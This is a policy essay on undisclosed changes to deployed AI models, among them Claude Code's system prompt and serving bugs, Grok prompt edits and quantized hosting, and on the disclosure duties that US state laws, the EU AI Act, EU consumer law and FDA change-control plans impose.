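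On April 16, the day it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more detail. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, and weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

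A tracker that ran 50 coding tasks a day would have had 200 results from those four days, far too few to detect a three-point drop. Users could easily have blamed the new model, because the instruction arrived with it. Comparing Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on the API, or checking whether Opus 4.6 had also got worse in Claude Code, would have helped to separate the instruction's effect from the new model's.

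The three changes affected different people at different times. A user who manually chose high effort in late March avoided the first problem but could still run into the second after a long break. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems at first. It has since promised to have more employees use the public version of Claude Code and to test every system prompt change on each model.

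### Faults that resemble cost cutting

During the 2025 incident, some users accused Anthropic of making Claude worse to save money. Anthropic denied this in *Model output quality* (2025), the incident's status page, and attributed the problems to unrelated bugs. The accusation was reasonable given what users could see. Quality varied from session to session and fell sharply after Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic, as it might if Anthropic were sending some requests to a cheaper model.

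In 2026 the symptoms fitted the theory even better, since less reasoning, shorter memory and briefer answers would all normally save computing power. But the memory bug probably increased Anthropic's costs, because its servers had to reprocess text they could otherwise have reused. Users who saw worse answers and a shrinking allowance might have concluded that Anthropic was giving them less for their money, when the bug was wasting both Anthropic's computing power and their allowance.

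Cost cutting and accidents also overlap, so a drop in quality can't always be classified as one or the other. Anthropic used the approximate method for choosing tokens because it was faster, and it introduced the buggy deletion of old reasoning to improve efficiency. Both measures lowered quality by mistake.

The lower default effort was different because Anthropic knew from its tests that it would reduce quality slightly. In the postmortem, Anthropic also wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." That is consistent with lowering the default only if "models" excludes product settings, or if deliberately trading some intelligence for speed doesn't count as degradation. Claude Code users experience the model and its settings together, so the denial is less reassuring to them than it sounds.

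### How far to trust a provider's account

A provider has deployment logs and old versions of the software, and it can remove changes one at a time, so its account is usually the best evidence of which layer changed and how. But the provider chooses which incidents to explain and how much to reveal, and it has a stake in the conclusion.

A bare denial of cost cutting is weak evidence. If an honest company would always deny it and a dishonest one would do so 95% of the time, the denial raises the odds of honesty by a factor of only 1.05. A detailed account is stronger evidence. In its 2025 postmortem, for example, Anthropic attributed the token-dropping bug to XLA, the Google compiler that translates programs for its TPUs, and said it was working with the compiler's engineers on a fix. Google would have known if that was false. Anthropic also disclosed embarrassing facts, such as its removal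 of a workaround that had been hiding the fault.

Even honest early accounts can be wrong. On September 9, 2025, Anthropic's status page listed two bugs, both marked resolved, and said one had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the models affected by the other bug. The postmortem then described three bugs and said the Sonnet 4 bug, a routing error, had affected 16% of that model's requests at its peak. Anthropic didn't finish deploying the routing fix on every platform until the middle of the month or later. This doesn't suggest deception, since engineers were still investigating, but anyone who treated the first account as final would have underestimated the problem.

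Outsiders can corroborate parts of such accounts. Anthropic published the wording of the April 2026 instruction, so a tester can send coding tasks to Opus 4.7 through the API with and without it. If the model normally succeeds on 80% of tasks, confirming a three-point drop would take about 2,900 tasks in each condition, or fewer if the tester pairs the results. A confirmed drop would show that the instruction could cause the decline. To check whether Claude Code sent the instruction, the tester could run the versions from before and after the fix and intercept their requests, as Huang did with other versions.

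Based on Anthropic's dates, none of the three problems should have affected an up-to-date copy of Claude Code between the fix on April 10 and the new instruction on April 16. Saved sessions from those days should therefore look about as good as sessions from before March 4. If they were clearly worse, Anthropic's explanation would be incomplete.

Outsiders can run similar checks on the July Grok incident, because xAI quoted the lines it blamed, but not on the May one, because xAI never released the altered instruction. When a company's account includes no wording, version or other detail that outsiders can test, they have to rely on the company's word.

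Motives are the hardest thing for outsiders to confirm. Euronews could confirm that Grok no longer avoided naming Musk, but not who had added the instruction or whether anyone had asked for it. Outsiders can show that brevity hurts Claude Code's coding by testing it, but not whether Anthropic wanted shorter answers for users' convenience or to save computing power.

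## What providers must disclose now, and what they disclose by choice

Anthropic and xAI each chose what to disclose when Anthropic released the wording of its faulty Claude Code instruction and xAI withheld Grok's altered prompt. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require AI companies to disclose some facts about their models, but most of these rules are meant to prevent disasters, and they often don't cover ordinary changes in behavior.

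Three cases help test each rule as if it had been in force at the time: OpenAI's April 2025 retraining of GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users; the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt; and a hosting company that quietly serves a 4-bit copy of another company's open-weight model.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires "frontier developers" to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Frontier developers are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

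The act doesn't define "substantially modified", so large developers in effect set their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need a new report. They must describe those criteria in a published safety framework. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report substantial modifications, but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to explain how they decide.

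Grok's edited prompt would probably not have counted. The act defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and it never mentions system prompts, filters or routing. It also defines an AI model broadly, as a "machine-based system" that turns inputs into outputs, so a model could arguably include its prompt. But a company writing its own test has little reason to read the definition that way.

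GPT-4o's retraining did change the weights, but OpenAI could reasonably have decided that the change wasn't substantial, because flattery is far less serious than the catastrophic risks the act covers. Those are risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

A report wouldn't necessarily have helped users anyway. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists what a report must contain: the developer's website and a way to make contact, the release date, the languages, the types of output, and the intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. Nothing on the list requires a developer to describe what it modified, so OpenAI could have filed a complete report on the new GPT-4o without mentioning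 that the model praised bad business plans.

Under the act, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer does not have to justify changes to the model itself. Ristea and Mavroudis's description of the act, as requiring developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification" to an AI system, therefore overstates the duty.

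The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An unauthorized change counts only if it alters a model's weights and causes death or injury, so the unauthorized change to Grok's prompt would not qualify. The act exempts the reports from public records law, so the public won't see them, but from 2027 the office will publish anonymized totals once a year.

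### Who decides what is "substantial"

Each large developer writes its own test for substantial modification, so the frameworks matter as much as the statute. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that it complies with SB 53, but it contains no such test. It lists system prompts among xAI's safeguards, along with safety training and filters, and says xAI uses a prompt to tell its models not to deceive users. An employee who edits that prompt can therefore weaken what xAI counts as a safeguard, and the framework doesn't indicate whether the public would hear about it.

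That framework also commits xAI to deploying a system only if it lies less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. If a prompt edit raised Grok's rate from 20% to 45%, Grok would lie more than twice as often on MASK and still be within the limit.

The version that took effect six months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), drops that figure and still has no test for substantial modification. It lists events that may lead xAI to run smaller evaluations and consider updating its evaluation report, including the release of an updated model, a serious incident, and a new use or integration that materially increases risk. This list is closer to a test, but it commits xAI to very little, because the passage uses "may" throughout and includes no promise to publish the results.

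Anthropic supports the same trigger. Its post *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) argues for a federal law that would require developers to update a model's system card, which describes its testing and risks, if they substantially modify the model. The post doesn't define a substantial modification.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take their trigger and much of their wording from California's law. The table uses the New York State Senate (2026) text of the RAISE amendment. For Illinois, it uses the General Assembly's engrossed version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official text from before final passage.

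| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | Public, no later than release | Public, no later than release | Public, no later than release |
| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
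| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act goes slightly further than California's law in requiring large developers to describe "in detail" how they decide that a modification is substantial. A developer with a framework as vague as xAI's may find this requirement harder to meet than California's. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it after any material change, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not its models.

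New York's rulemaking power is the most promising provision for getting silent changes disclosed. The new office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could therefore try to require a public log of model changes without a new statute, although a developer might argue in court that routine changes fall outside the act's purpose.

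Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the engrossed bill, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer checks each year whether the developer has complied, and may see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a user who suspects a hidden change can't sue under it.

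An auditor could find that a developer had ignored its own test for substantial modification. This would be an improvement, since outsiders can't check that now. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, not whether the model behaves as it did last month. A developer whose test excludes prompt edits can make many of them and still pass the audit.

### Hosts are outside the state laws

None of the three laws would have applied to the host with the 4-bit copy. Under New York's law, companies that only host or deploy other developers' models are not frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). California and Illinois define the term in nearly the same way.

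Many of the models involved are also too small. The computing power needed to train a language model is roughly

$$C\approx 6\,N\,D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its family, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the states' threshold.

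This leaves out the providers where outsiders have found the most changes. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected in 2025, 34 were at Chutes, Fireworks, Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe, which mainly serve other organizations' open-weight models. Even if the state laws had covered every change by a frontier developer, they would have applied to at most three of the 37.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the frontier AI bills before it. One of them, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, defines catastrophic risk a little more broadly than the states do. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), adds help with cyber weapons to the definition and replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance that isn't publicly available. Trahan has since revised the bill. A duty to report model changes based on this definition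 would still not cover flattery, shorter answers or lower precision.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers many more models. Its duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the American figure.

Article 53 requires a provider to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture, training, testing and evaluation results. The provider must also keep a shorter set of information current for companies that build products on the model. These duties have no "substantially modified" threshold, so OpenAI would have had to revise its documentation if the April 2025 retraining had made any of it inaccurate. Users still wouldn't have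 seen the revision, because the only model document that Article 53 requires providers to publish is a summary of the training content.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its transparency chapter agree to update their documentation when they release a new version of a model, and to keep the old documentation for ten years after the model's release. An investigator could compare the old and new documentation long after the change, which outsiders can't do for most closed models.

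Stricter duties apply to models that may pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the Code's safety chapter, the developer sends the AI Office a report that includes the system prompt and explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reason to think that something has materially undermined this explanation, such as further training, new tools or more computing power for answering. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed model.

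The Code fits two of the test cases better than the American laws do. Harmful manipulation is one of its four main systemic risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a risk tier for it. A regulator could at least ask whether a model that validated people's doubts and encouraged impulsive actions had become more manipulative. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, though not the other two, so the AI Office would also have had a copy of Grok's original prompt. But xAI would have had to report the edit to that prompt only if the edit undermined the case for accepting Grok's risks.

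Changes made to cut costs mostly fall outside these duties. The Code's example concerns an increase in computing power, because extra reasoning can make a model more dangerous. Quantization and lower reasoning effort usually make a model slightly less capable. A host that compresses another company's model also doesn't become its provider. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for becoming a provider at about a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and quantization needs almost none.

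Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its API or source code, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission could use these powers to settle questions that outsiders can't, such as whether a company retrained a closed model, but somebody first has to give it a reason to investigate, perhaps logprob records or a failed identity test.

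### Consumer law

The rule that best fits silent changes is Article 19 of Directive 2019/770, an EU consumer law rather than an AI law. The directive covers digital content and services that consumers receive in exchange for money or, in many cases, personal data. Article 19 applies when a company supplies a service over time and changes it beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, the change must not cost the consumer anything extra, and the company must clearly tell the consumer about it.

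If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can then cancel free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost.

Article 19 doesn't depend on which layer of the system changed. A ChatGPT subscriber in France could have argued that OpenAI owed users clear notice of GPT-4o's new personality, and a Grok subscriber could have argued the same about a deliberate prompt edit. OpenAI might have replied that the update was routine maintenance or that its effect was minor. The directive's introductory text also accepts a growing number of users as a possible reason for a change, so a provider short of chips might cite user growth to justify lower reasoning effort, though it would still have to inform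 consumers of the change.

Article 19 doesn't require a company to announce an accidental fault, but the company does have to repair a service that no longer conforms to the contract. For a continuous service such as a subscription, the company also has the burden of proving that the service conformed. This helps users, who rarely have access to deployment logs, but they still have to show some sign that the service was faulty.

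The directive's main weakness is that it protects only consumers. It doesn't cover a hospital, software company or university that buys API access for its work, and those customers are the most likely to need a model to give the same answers every month. A business that buys the 4-bit Llama would have to rely on its contract.

American law has no equivalent duty to announce changes. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices, and the FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Many state laws are similar and let consumers sue. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, for example, bans presenting a service as of a particular quality or grade when it is of another.

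These laws work best against false claims. A host that advertised full precision but served 4-bit weights would clearly be at legal risk. If it had advertised only "Llama 3.1 70B", it could argue that a 4-bit copy is still Llama 3.1 70B, and a court would have to decide what customers reasonably expect. A company that secretly retrained a model would also take a much greater legal risk if it had promised that the weights were fixed than if it had promised nothing. Google's statement that its stable models "usually don't change" therefore carries less legal risk than OpenAI's assurance that behavior will "remain consistent", but it is less useful to customers.

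### What companies disclose by choice

Since the law requires little, most of what users know comes from voluntary disclosure. Developers who use an API get the most information, through changelogs, emailed notices and documentation on model names. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish deprecation schedules. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, so testers have time to collect a final set of answers from it.

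People who use the chat apps get less precise information. OpenAI announces updates to ChatGPT's models but doesn't always say which layer changed, as with GPT-5.6 Sol's new style. Anthropic and xAI have published their main chatbots' system prompts, but the files xAI published did not include the line about offending people that xAI partly blamed for Grok's July 2025 failure.

Companies usually explain faults only after users have complained. OpenAI published its fuller account of the GPT-4o update 8 days after the rollout began. Anthropic published its postmortem on three infrastructure bugs 43 days after the earliest one started, and explained Claude Code's memory bug 28 days after it appeared. Part of each delay was unavoidable, since engineers can't explain a fault they haven't found. But a researcher who used Claude in mid-August 2025 didn't learn until September that some of the results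 might be unreliable. None of these faults would count as a critical safety incident under the state laws, so the laws' 15-day and 72-hour deadlines wouldn't have applied.

Asking a company directly has not worked well. Chauvin and colleagues report how four providers responded. Two declined to share details and two didn't answer, even though the researchers had dates and measurements, far more evidence than an ordinary customer would have. Parasail did confirm its hardware switch, which shows that a host can answer such a question.

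### What the terms of service allow

The contracts generally leave companies free to make changes. Under its 2025 terms of use, OpenAI can update its services in the usual course of developing them or for safety reasons. It promises 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that seriously disadvantage users, but that promise didn't cover retraining GPT-4o, which left the terms unchanged.

Anthropic's consumer terms from the same year allowed it to modify, suspend or discontinue the service without notice. But Google promised in its general terms to give reasonable advance notice of material changes that harm people's use of a service, except in urgent situations such as security threats and abuse. A one-point drop in accuracy probably wouldn't count as material under those terms.

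Such clauses don't remove an EU consumer's rights under Article 19, which consumers can't waive by contract in advance. Business customers can negotiate their own terms, and a large buyer might obtain a promise about model versions or notice of changes. A small developer who accepts the standard contract can rely on little beyond the provider's documentation and the general law on misleading claims.

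### Which changes the rules reach

The table applies these rules to the main kinds of change. Its entries are interpretations of the texts, not rulings by courts or regulators. "Risk report" means the report to the AI Office under the EU's Code. The last column includes state consumer laws.

| Kind of change | California, New York and Illinois AI laws | EU AI Act and Code | EU consumer rule | US law on deception |
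| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining that adds dangerous capabilities | Public report | Updated risk report before release | Notice to consumers | Only if it makes a claim misleading |
| Ordinary safety or preference training | Only if the developer's own test counts it as substantial | Updated documentation; risk report only if the risk case weakens | Notice to consumers | Only if it makes a claim misleading |
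| Edited system prompt | Probably not | Only if the risk case weakens | Notice if the edit modifies the service | Only if it makes a claim misleading |
| New filter or hidden routing | Probably not | Only if the risk case weakens | Notice if it modifies the service | Possible if users paid to choose a particular model |
| Quantization by the developer | Probably not | Updated documentation at most | Notice if it modifies the service | Possible if the developer promised fixed weights |
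| Quantization by a host | No | No | Notice to consumers, none to businesses | Possible if the host misdescribes the model |
| Smaller model under the old name | Only if the smaller model is itself a new frontier model | Documentation for the smaller model | Notice, and probably a right to cancel | Strong case |
| Lower default reasoning effort | No | Probably not | Notice, and a right to cancel if the harm is more than minor | Only if it makes a claim misleading |
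| Accidental serving fault | Only if it causes a critical safety incident | Only if it causes a serious incident | Repair, but no duty to announce | Unlikely, unless the company knew and misled users |

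## What providers should have to disclose

In most cases, the law lets a company compress a model, rewrite its system prompt or lower its default reasoning effort without telling the businesses that build on it. The argument for requiring disclosure is that people rely on a model to behave the same way from month to month, but only the provider knows when it changes the model. Users can often detect a change but seldom find its cause, and telling them would be a small burden on the provider.

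### Testing the premises

Chauvin and colleagues name three groups that rely on stable behavior: developers who don't want their products to break, researchers who want others to repeat their experiments, and regulators who check a model once and assume the company will keep serving it. Ristea and Mavroudis add outside auditors, who may certify a model before its release and then have no way to confirm that the public got the same one. They also write that regulators in Europe and the United States acted after reports in December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualized images of minors, but it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which one xAI had deployed to fix the problem.

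Some of this reliance is more reasonable than the rest. A researcher who used a dated snapshot followed the provider's own advice and has a strong claim to be told about changes. A developer who used chat-latest chose a name that OpenAI says will point to different models over time, and can fairly ask only for the date of each switch. ChatGPT subscribers, who have no option to choose a snapshot, can't reasonably expect the app never to change, but they can expect to get the model they selected and to be told if the company knowingly makes it worse.

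A provider knows about the changes it makes deliberately, but it may not know about its bugs. Anthropic needed weeks to find its 2025 faults, and no rule can make a company disclose a fault it hasn't found. A provider can also know what it changed without knowing the effect. This happened when OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, because its launch tests didn't check for flattery.

The evidence for the third premise is good, and it doesn't remove the need for a duty to disclose. Outsiders can detect a change for 14 cents a year, but only on endpoints that return logprobs, and an alarm only starts the search for a cause. tianpan.co's *Your Model Update Is a Breaking Change*, a blog post for developers, describes four unnamed companies affected by the same update. One sees wordier summaries, another broken data files, a third more refusals and a fourth badly formatted commands. Each spends days searching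 its own code for the fault. The post gives no evidence that the incident happened, but the wasted time it describes is plausible, and a one-sentence notice from the provider would have prevented most of it.

The cost of disclosure depends on what a notice must contain. A company that changes twenty things a day presumably records them already, because its engineers need the record to undo a bad release. It could publish a line for each change almost automatically. Testing every change on thousands of questions or having a lawyer review every line would cost far more.

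The four premises therefore support a fairly narrow duty. Providers should give short, factual notice of deliberate changes, especially to model versions they present as fixed, and should report faults once they find them.

### Objections

Announcing a safety fix can help attackers. If a provider says it has blocked a trick for getting dangerous chemistry instructions, people learn that the trick existed. They may find a rewording that gets past the new filter, or try the original on other companies' models.

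Software companies face the same problem, and they commonly fix a flaw first and publish the details later. Providers of hosted models can do this more safely because they can update every copy at once, leaving no customer on the vulnerable version. An attacker whose jailbreak has stopped working already knows that something changed, and would learn almost nothing more from a notice such as "October 3: safety filter changed." A researcher, however, would learn from it that refusal rates measured in September may be out of date.

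This reply is weaker for safeguards that depend on secrecy, like the one Anthropic first built into Fable 5. A provider can disclose that such a safeguard exists without saying when it operates, as Anthropic did. But users then have reason to suspect the safeguard whenever they get a poor answer.

Announcing a change can also bias an experiment, because users who know they have the new version rate it partly on what they expect from it. Medical researchers deal with this by asking people to join a trial without telling them which treatment they will get. A provider could likewise say that it runs experiments, let people opt out, and, when each experiment ends, publish its dates and the share of users affected. The results would be somewhat less representative, because people who opt out may differ from those who stay. On dated API names, providers should experiment only on customers who have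 agreed to it, since a hidden change there can spoil experiments that other people are running on the model.

A public log of changes is useful even if hardly anyone reads it regularly, because a researcher whose results shift in June can check what changed that month. The provider can save emails for large changes, since customers who were emailed about every change would soon learn to ignore the important ones. It can also add to each API response a code that changes only when the log does, so that customers' software can watch for it. OpenAI's system_fingerprint can't serve this purpose, because a single model name returns many different codes in the same period.

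Detailed disclosures can expose trade secrets. A system prompt may reveal an unreleased feature, and a description of new training data may help a competitor. One proposal, from tianpan.co, is to publish changes in behavior, such as a 14% increase in typical answer length, without explaining how the company produced them. A provider can also disclose only the type of change. Even "numerical precision changed" hints to competitors about the provider's costs, but a customer still paying the old price has good reason to want to know.

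Finally, providers might delay good fixes to avoid paperwork. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements to surgical AI from patients unless companies can get planned changes authorized in advance. That is a serious objection to requiring approval before each change, but a much weaker one to requiring a log of changes. OpenAI added its instructions against flattery late on a Sunday, and a rule requiring a log entry by Monday evening wouldn't have delayed them.

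However, if a company has to report only the harm it measures, it has a reason to measure less.

### Timing, audience and stable snapshots

A provider should publish the date and type of a change immediately, even if it explains the change later. A late explanation still lets a researcher correct a paper, but it doesn't help a hospital that used the changed model in the meantime. An entry on the day of the change might read: "June 3, 14:00 UTC. System prompt changed. All users of the coding app. API not affected." If the change fixed a security problem, the provider could publish the explanation a month later.

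Confidential notice to a regulator would protect secrets and give investigators a record that the company couldn't quietly rewrite. But developers wouldn't see it, so it wouldn't help them decide when to rerun tests, and a regulator that received thousands of entries would probably read them only after a complaint. Confidential notice works best for details that a public log leaves out.

Stable snapshots could replace some notices by keeping the old configuration available, so that people who need consistency can ignore updates. For research this is better than any notice, because researchers can repeat an experiment instead of only learning that their results may no longer hold. But today's snapshots usually fix only the weights, and the provider can still change filters and serving software. Snapshots also tie up chips, people who use chat apps can't choose them, and a provider that has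 just blocked a jailbreak can't leave the unprotected version open to everyone.

tianpan.co proposes that providers guarantee each model name a minimum lifetime and cap how far its behavior may drift on a published test during that time. The post concedes that no vendor could prove such a limit for behavior in general, because there are too many possible inputs to check. A provider could still promise to stay within the limit on the published test, and customers could check that promise themselves.

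### What should trigger a notice

A disclosure rule also has to define which changes providers must report. It could cover any change to the served configuration, any measured shift in behavior above a threshold, or any change to a listed layer. The table applies each of these triggers to four cases.

| Case | Any configuration change | Measured shift above a threshold | Change to a listed layer |
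| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New jailbreak filter | Yes | Only if the test includes similar prompts | Yes |
| Lower default reasoning effort | Yes | Probably, if the test is hard enough | Yes |
| Quantized replacement | Yes | Perhaps at 4 bits, rarely at 8 | Yes, if the list includes precision |
| Routing bug | Perhaps as a routine update that hides the fault | Only if the average falls far enough | Not until the provider finds it |

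Requiring providers to disclose every configuration change has the advantage of leaving them no room for judgment, but the log would fill up with entries about replaced chips and minor software patches. Chauvin and colleagues propose a slightly narrower rule, under which providers disclose any systematic change that affects outputs. In practice this covers nearly as much, since even a new chip usually counts.

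A threshold is closer to what most users care about, but measurement noise makes it hard to apply. Suppose a provider tests its model on 1,000 questions before and after each change, the model gets about 80% right, and the provider must issue a notice if the score rises or falls by at least two points. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time, so a provider making 20 harmless changes a week would send about five false notices. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would take about 5,300 questions per test, and the comparison would still miss a real two-point drop about half the time.

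An average score can also miss harm to some users. At its peak, Anthropic's routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. If those requests succeeded ten percentage points less often, the overall score would fall by only 1.6 points, below the threshold, even though some users kept getting the worse answers. An update might also raise accuracy from 80% to 82% because 7% of answers went from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong. A developer whose product depends on that 5% would see the update as a failure. The site tianpan.co recommends publishing the share of newly wrong answers, which Apple researchers call "negative flips", along with separate results by topic and format.

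If the rule lists the layers whose changes require notice, a provider knows it owes a notice as soon as it decides to change one, and it can't avoid the duty by skipping a test. The list should include weights, numerical precision, system prompts, filters, rules for choosing between models, and default settings. It would need regular updates, because companies keep adding layers. For example, a list written in 2024 could easily have missed the safety summaries that ChatGPT now carries from one conversation to the next.

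The best rule would combine these triggers. A change to a listed layer would require a log entry, and a large measured shift would also require a direct notice to customers. Neither trigger would reliably catch a routing bug when it starts, so providers should also have to report a fault once they confirm it, including the dates, the models and the share of requests affected. Anthropic voluntarily published most of this information in its 2025 postmortem.

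### Whether to require a motive

Users often want to know why a company changed a model even more than what it changed. But a company can have several motives at once, and outsiders can rarely check any of them. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to shorten waits, for example, it may also have wanted to save computing power. If companies had to publish a motive for every change, they would probably write "to improve the user experience" each time, which would be hard to disprove and give users no useful information.

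Requiring a statement might still discourage companies from making some changes they would be embarrassed to explain, because they would risk being caught in a specific lie.

Requiring companies to disclose a change's expected effect, including any known loss, would be more useful than requiring them to disclose their reasons. Anyone could test a claim such as "shorter waits, slightly lower scores on hard tasks." The company could keep a dated internal record of its reasons, which a regulator could demand if the public description was misleading. Any reasons the company chose to publish would still have to be true.

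### Lessons from medical software

In the United States, makers of AI medical devices generally need new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets them get certain changes authorized in advance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress formally authorized them.

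Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts: a description of each planned modification, the methods for developing, testing and releasing it, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The maker sets the pass marks before making the change. If a modification fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the problem, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the modification.

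*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The updated version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears). The developers put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also compared the update with the previous version on subgroups of patients, to confirm that it wasn't worse for any of them.

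AI companies could borrow several features of these plans. The FDA recommends testing a modified device against both the original and the latest version, which guards against slow decline. If a rule required notice only when a model scored at least two points below the previous version, a model could lose ten points over ten updates, one point at a time, without triggering a notice. The FDA also recommends that makers use the device's labeling to tell users about the plan and how they will learn of changes, for example through a version history. Public summaries can leave out trade secrets. The plans are also enforceable, since a maker that departs from one may face seizure of its product or a court order.

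The analogy fails in other respects. Fibresolve has one use, and its developers can test it on patients whose diagnoses they know, whereas a general chatbot has thousands of uses, most without agreed pass marks. The FDA also wants each plan to contain a limited number of specific changes, but updates to generative AI can be hard to specify in advance, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out. For example, a company can give only a general description of a filter against a jailbreak that nobody has invented yet.

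The plans are for changes that maintain or improve a device's safety or effectiveness, so they offer no model for a provider that knowingly makes answers slightly worse to cut costs. They aren't yet standard even for medical devices. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024 (16.7%) had such a plan.

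In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which isn't guidance and proposes no change in policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a device built on another company's language model may change when that company updates the model, and that the options under consideration range from internal documentation to FDA authorization before the change. The FDA also asked how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, perhaps through contracts or technical controls. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that current rules require new checks after a design change, but a generative system's performance may drift even when its design hasn't changed.

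One idea in the discussion paper is a voluntary file in which a model's developer would give the FDA confidential information. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the agency as wanting these files to include "update notification commitments" but recognizing developers' "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the quoted phrases point to a real gap. A device maker has to show that its product remains safe, while the model's supplier may be free to change the model without telling the device maker. This is a strong argument for requiring providers to notify business customers, whom consumer law doesn't protect.

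### Making notices checkable

A disclosure duty is more useful if outsiders can catch a provider that breaks it. Chauvin and colleagues hope that users will demand logprobs, especially for open-weight models, because logprobs make monitoring so cheap. They acknowledge, however, that researchers have also used logprobs to recover hidden prompts and work out parts of a closed model's design. A provider could reduce that risk by returning logprobs only for a fixed set of test prompts, but it could then hide a change by treating those prompts differently.

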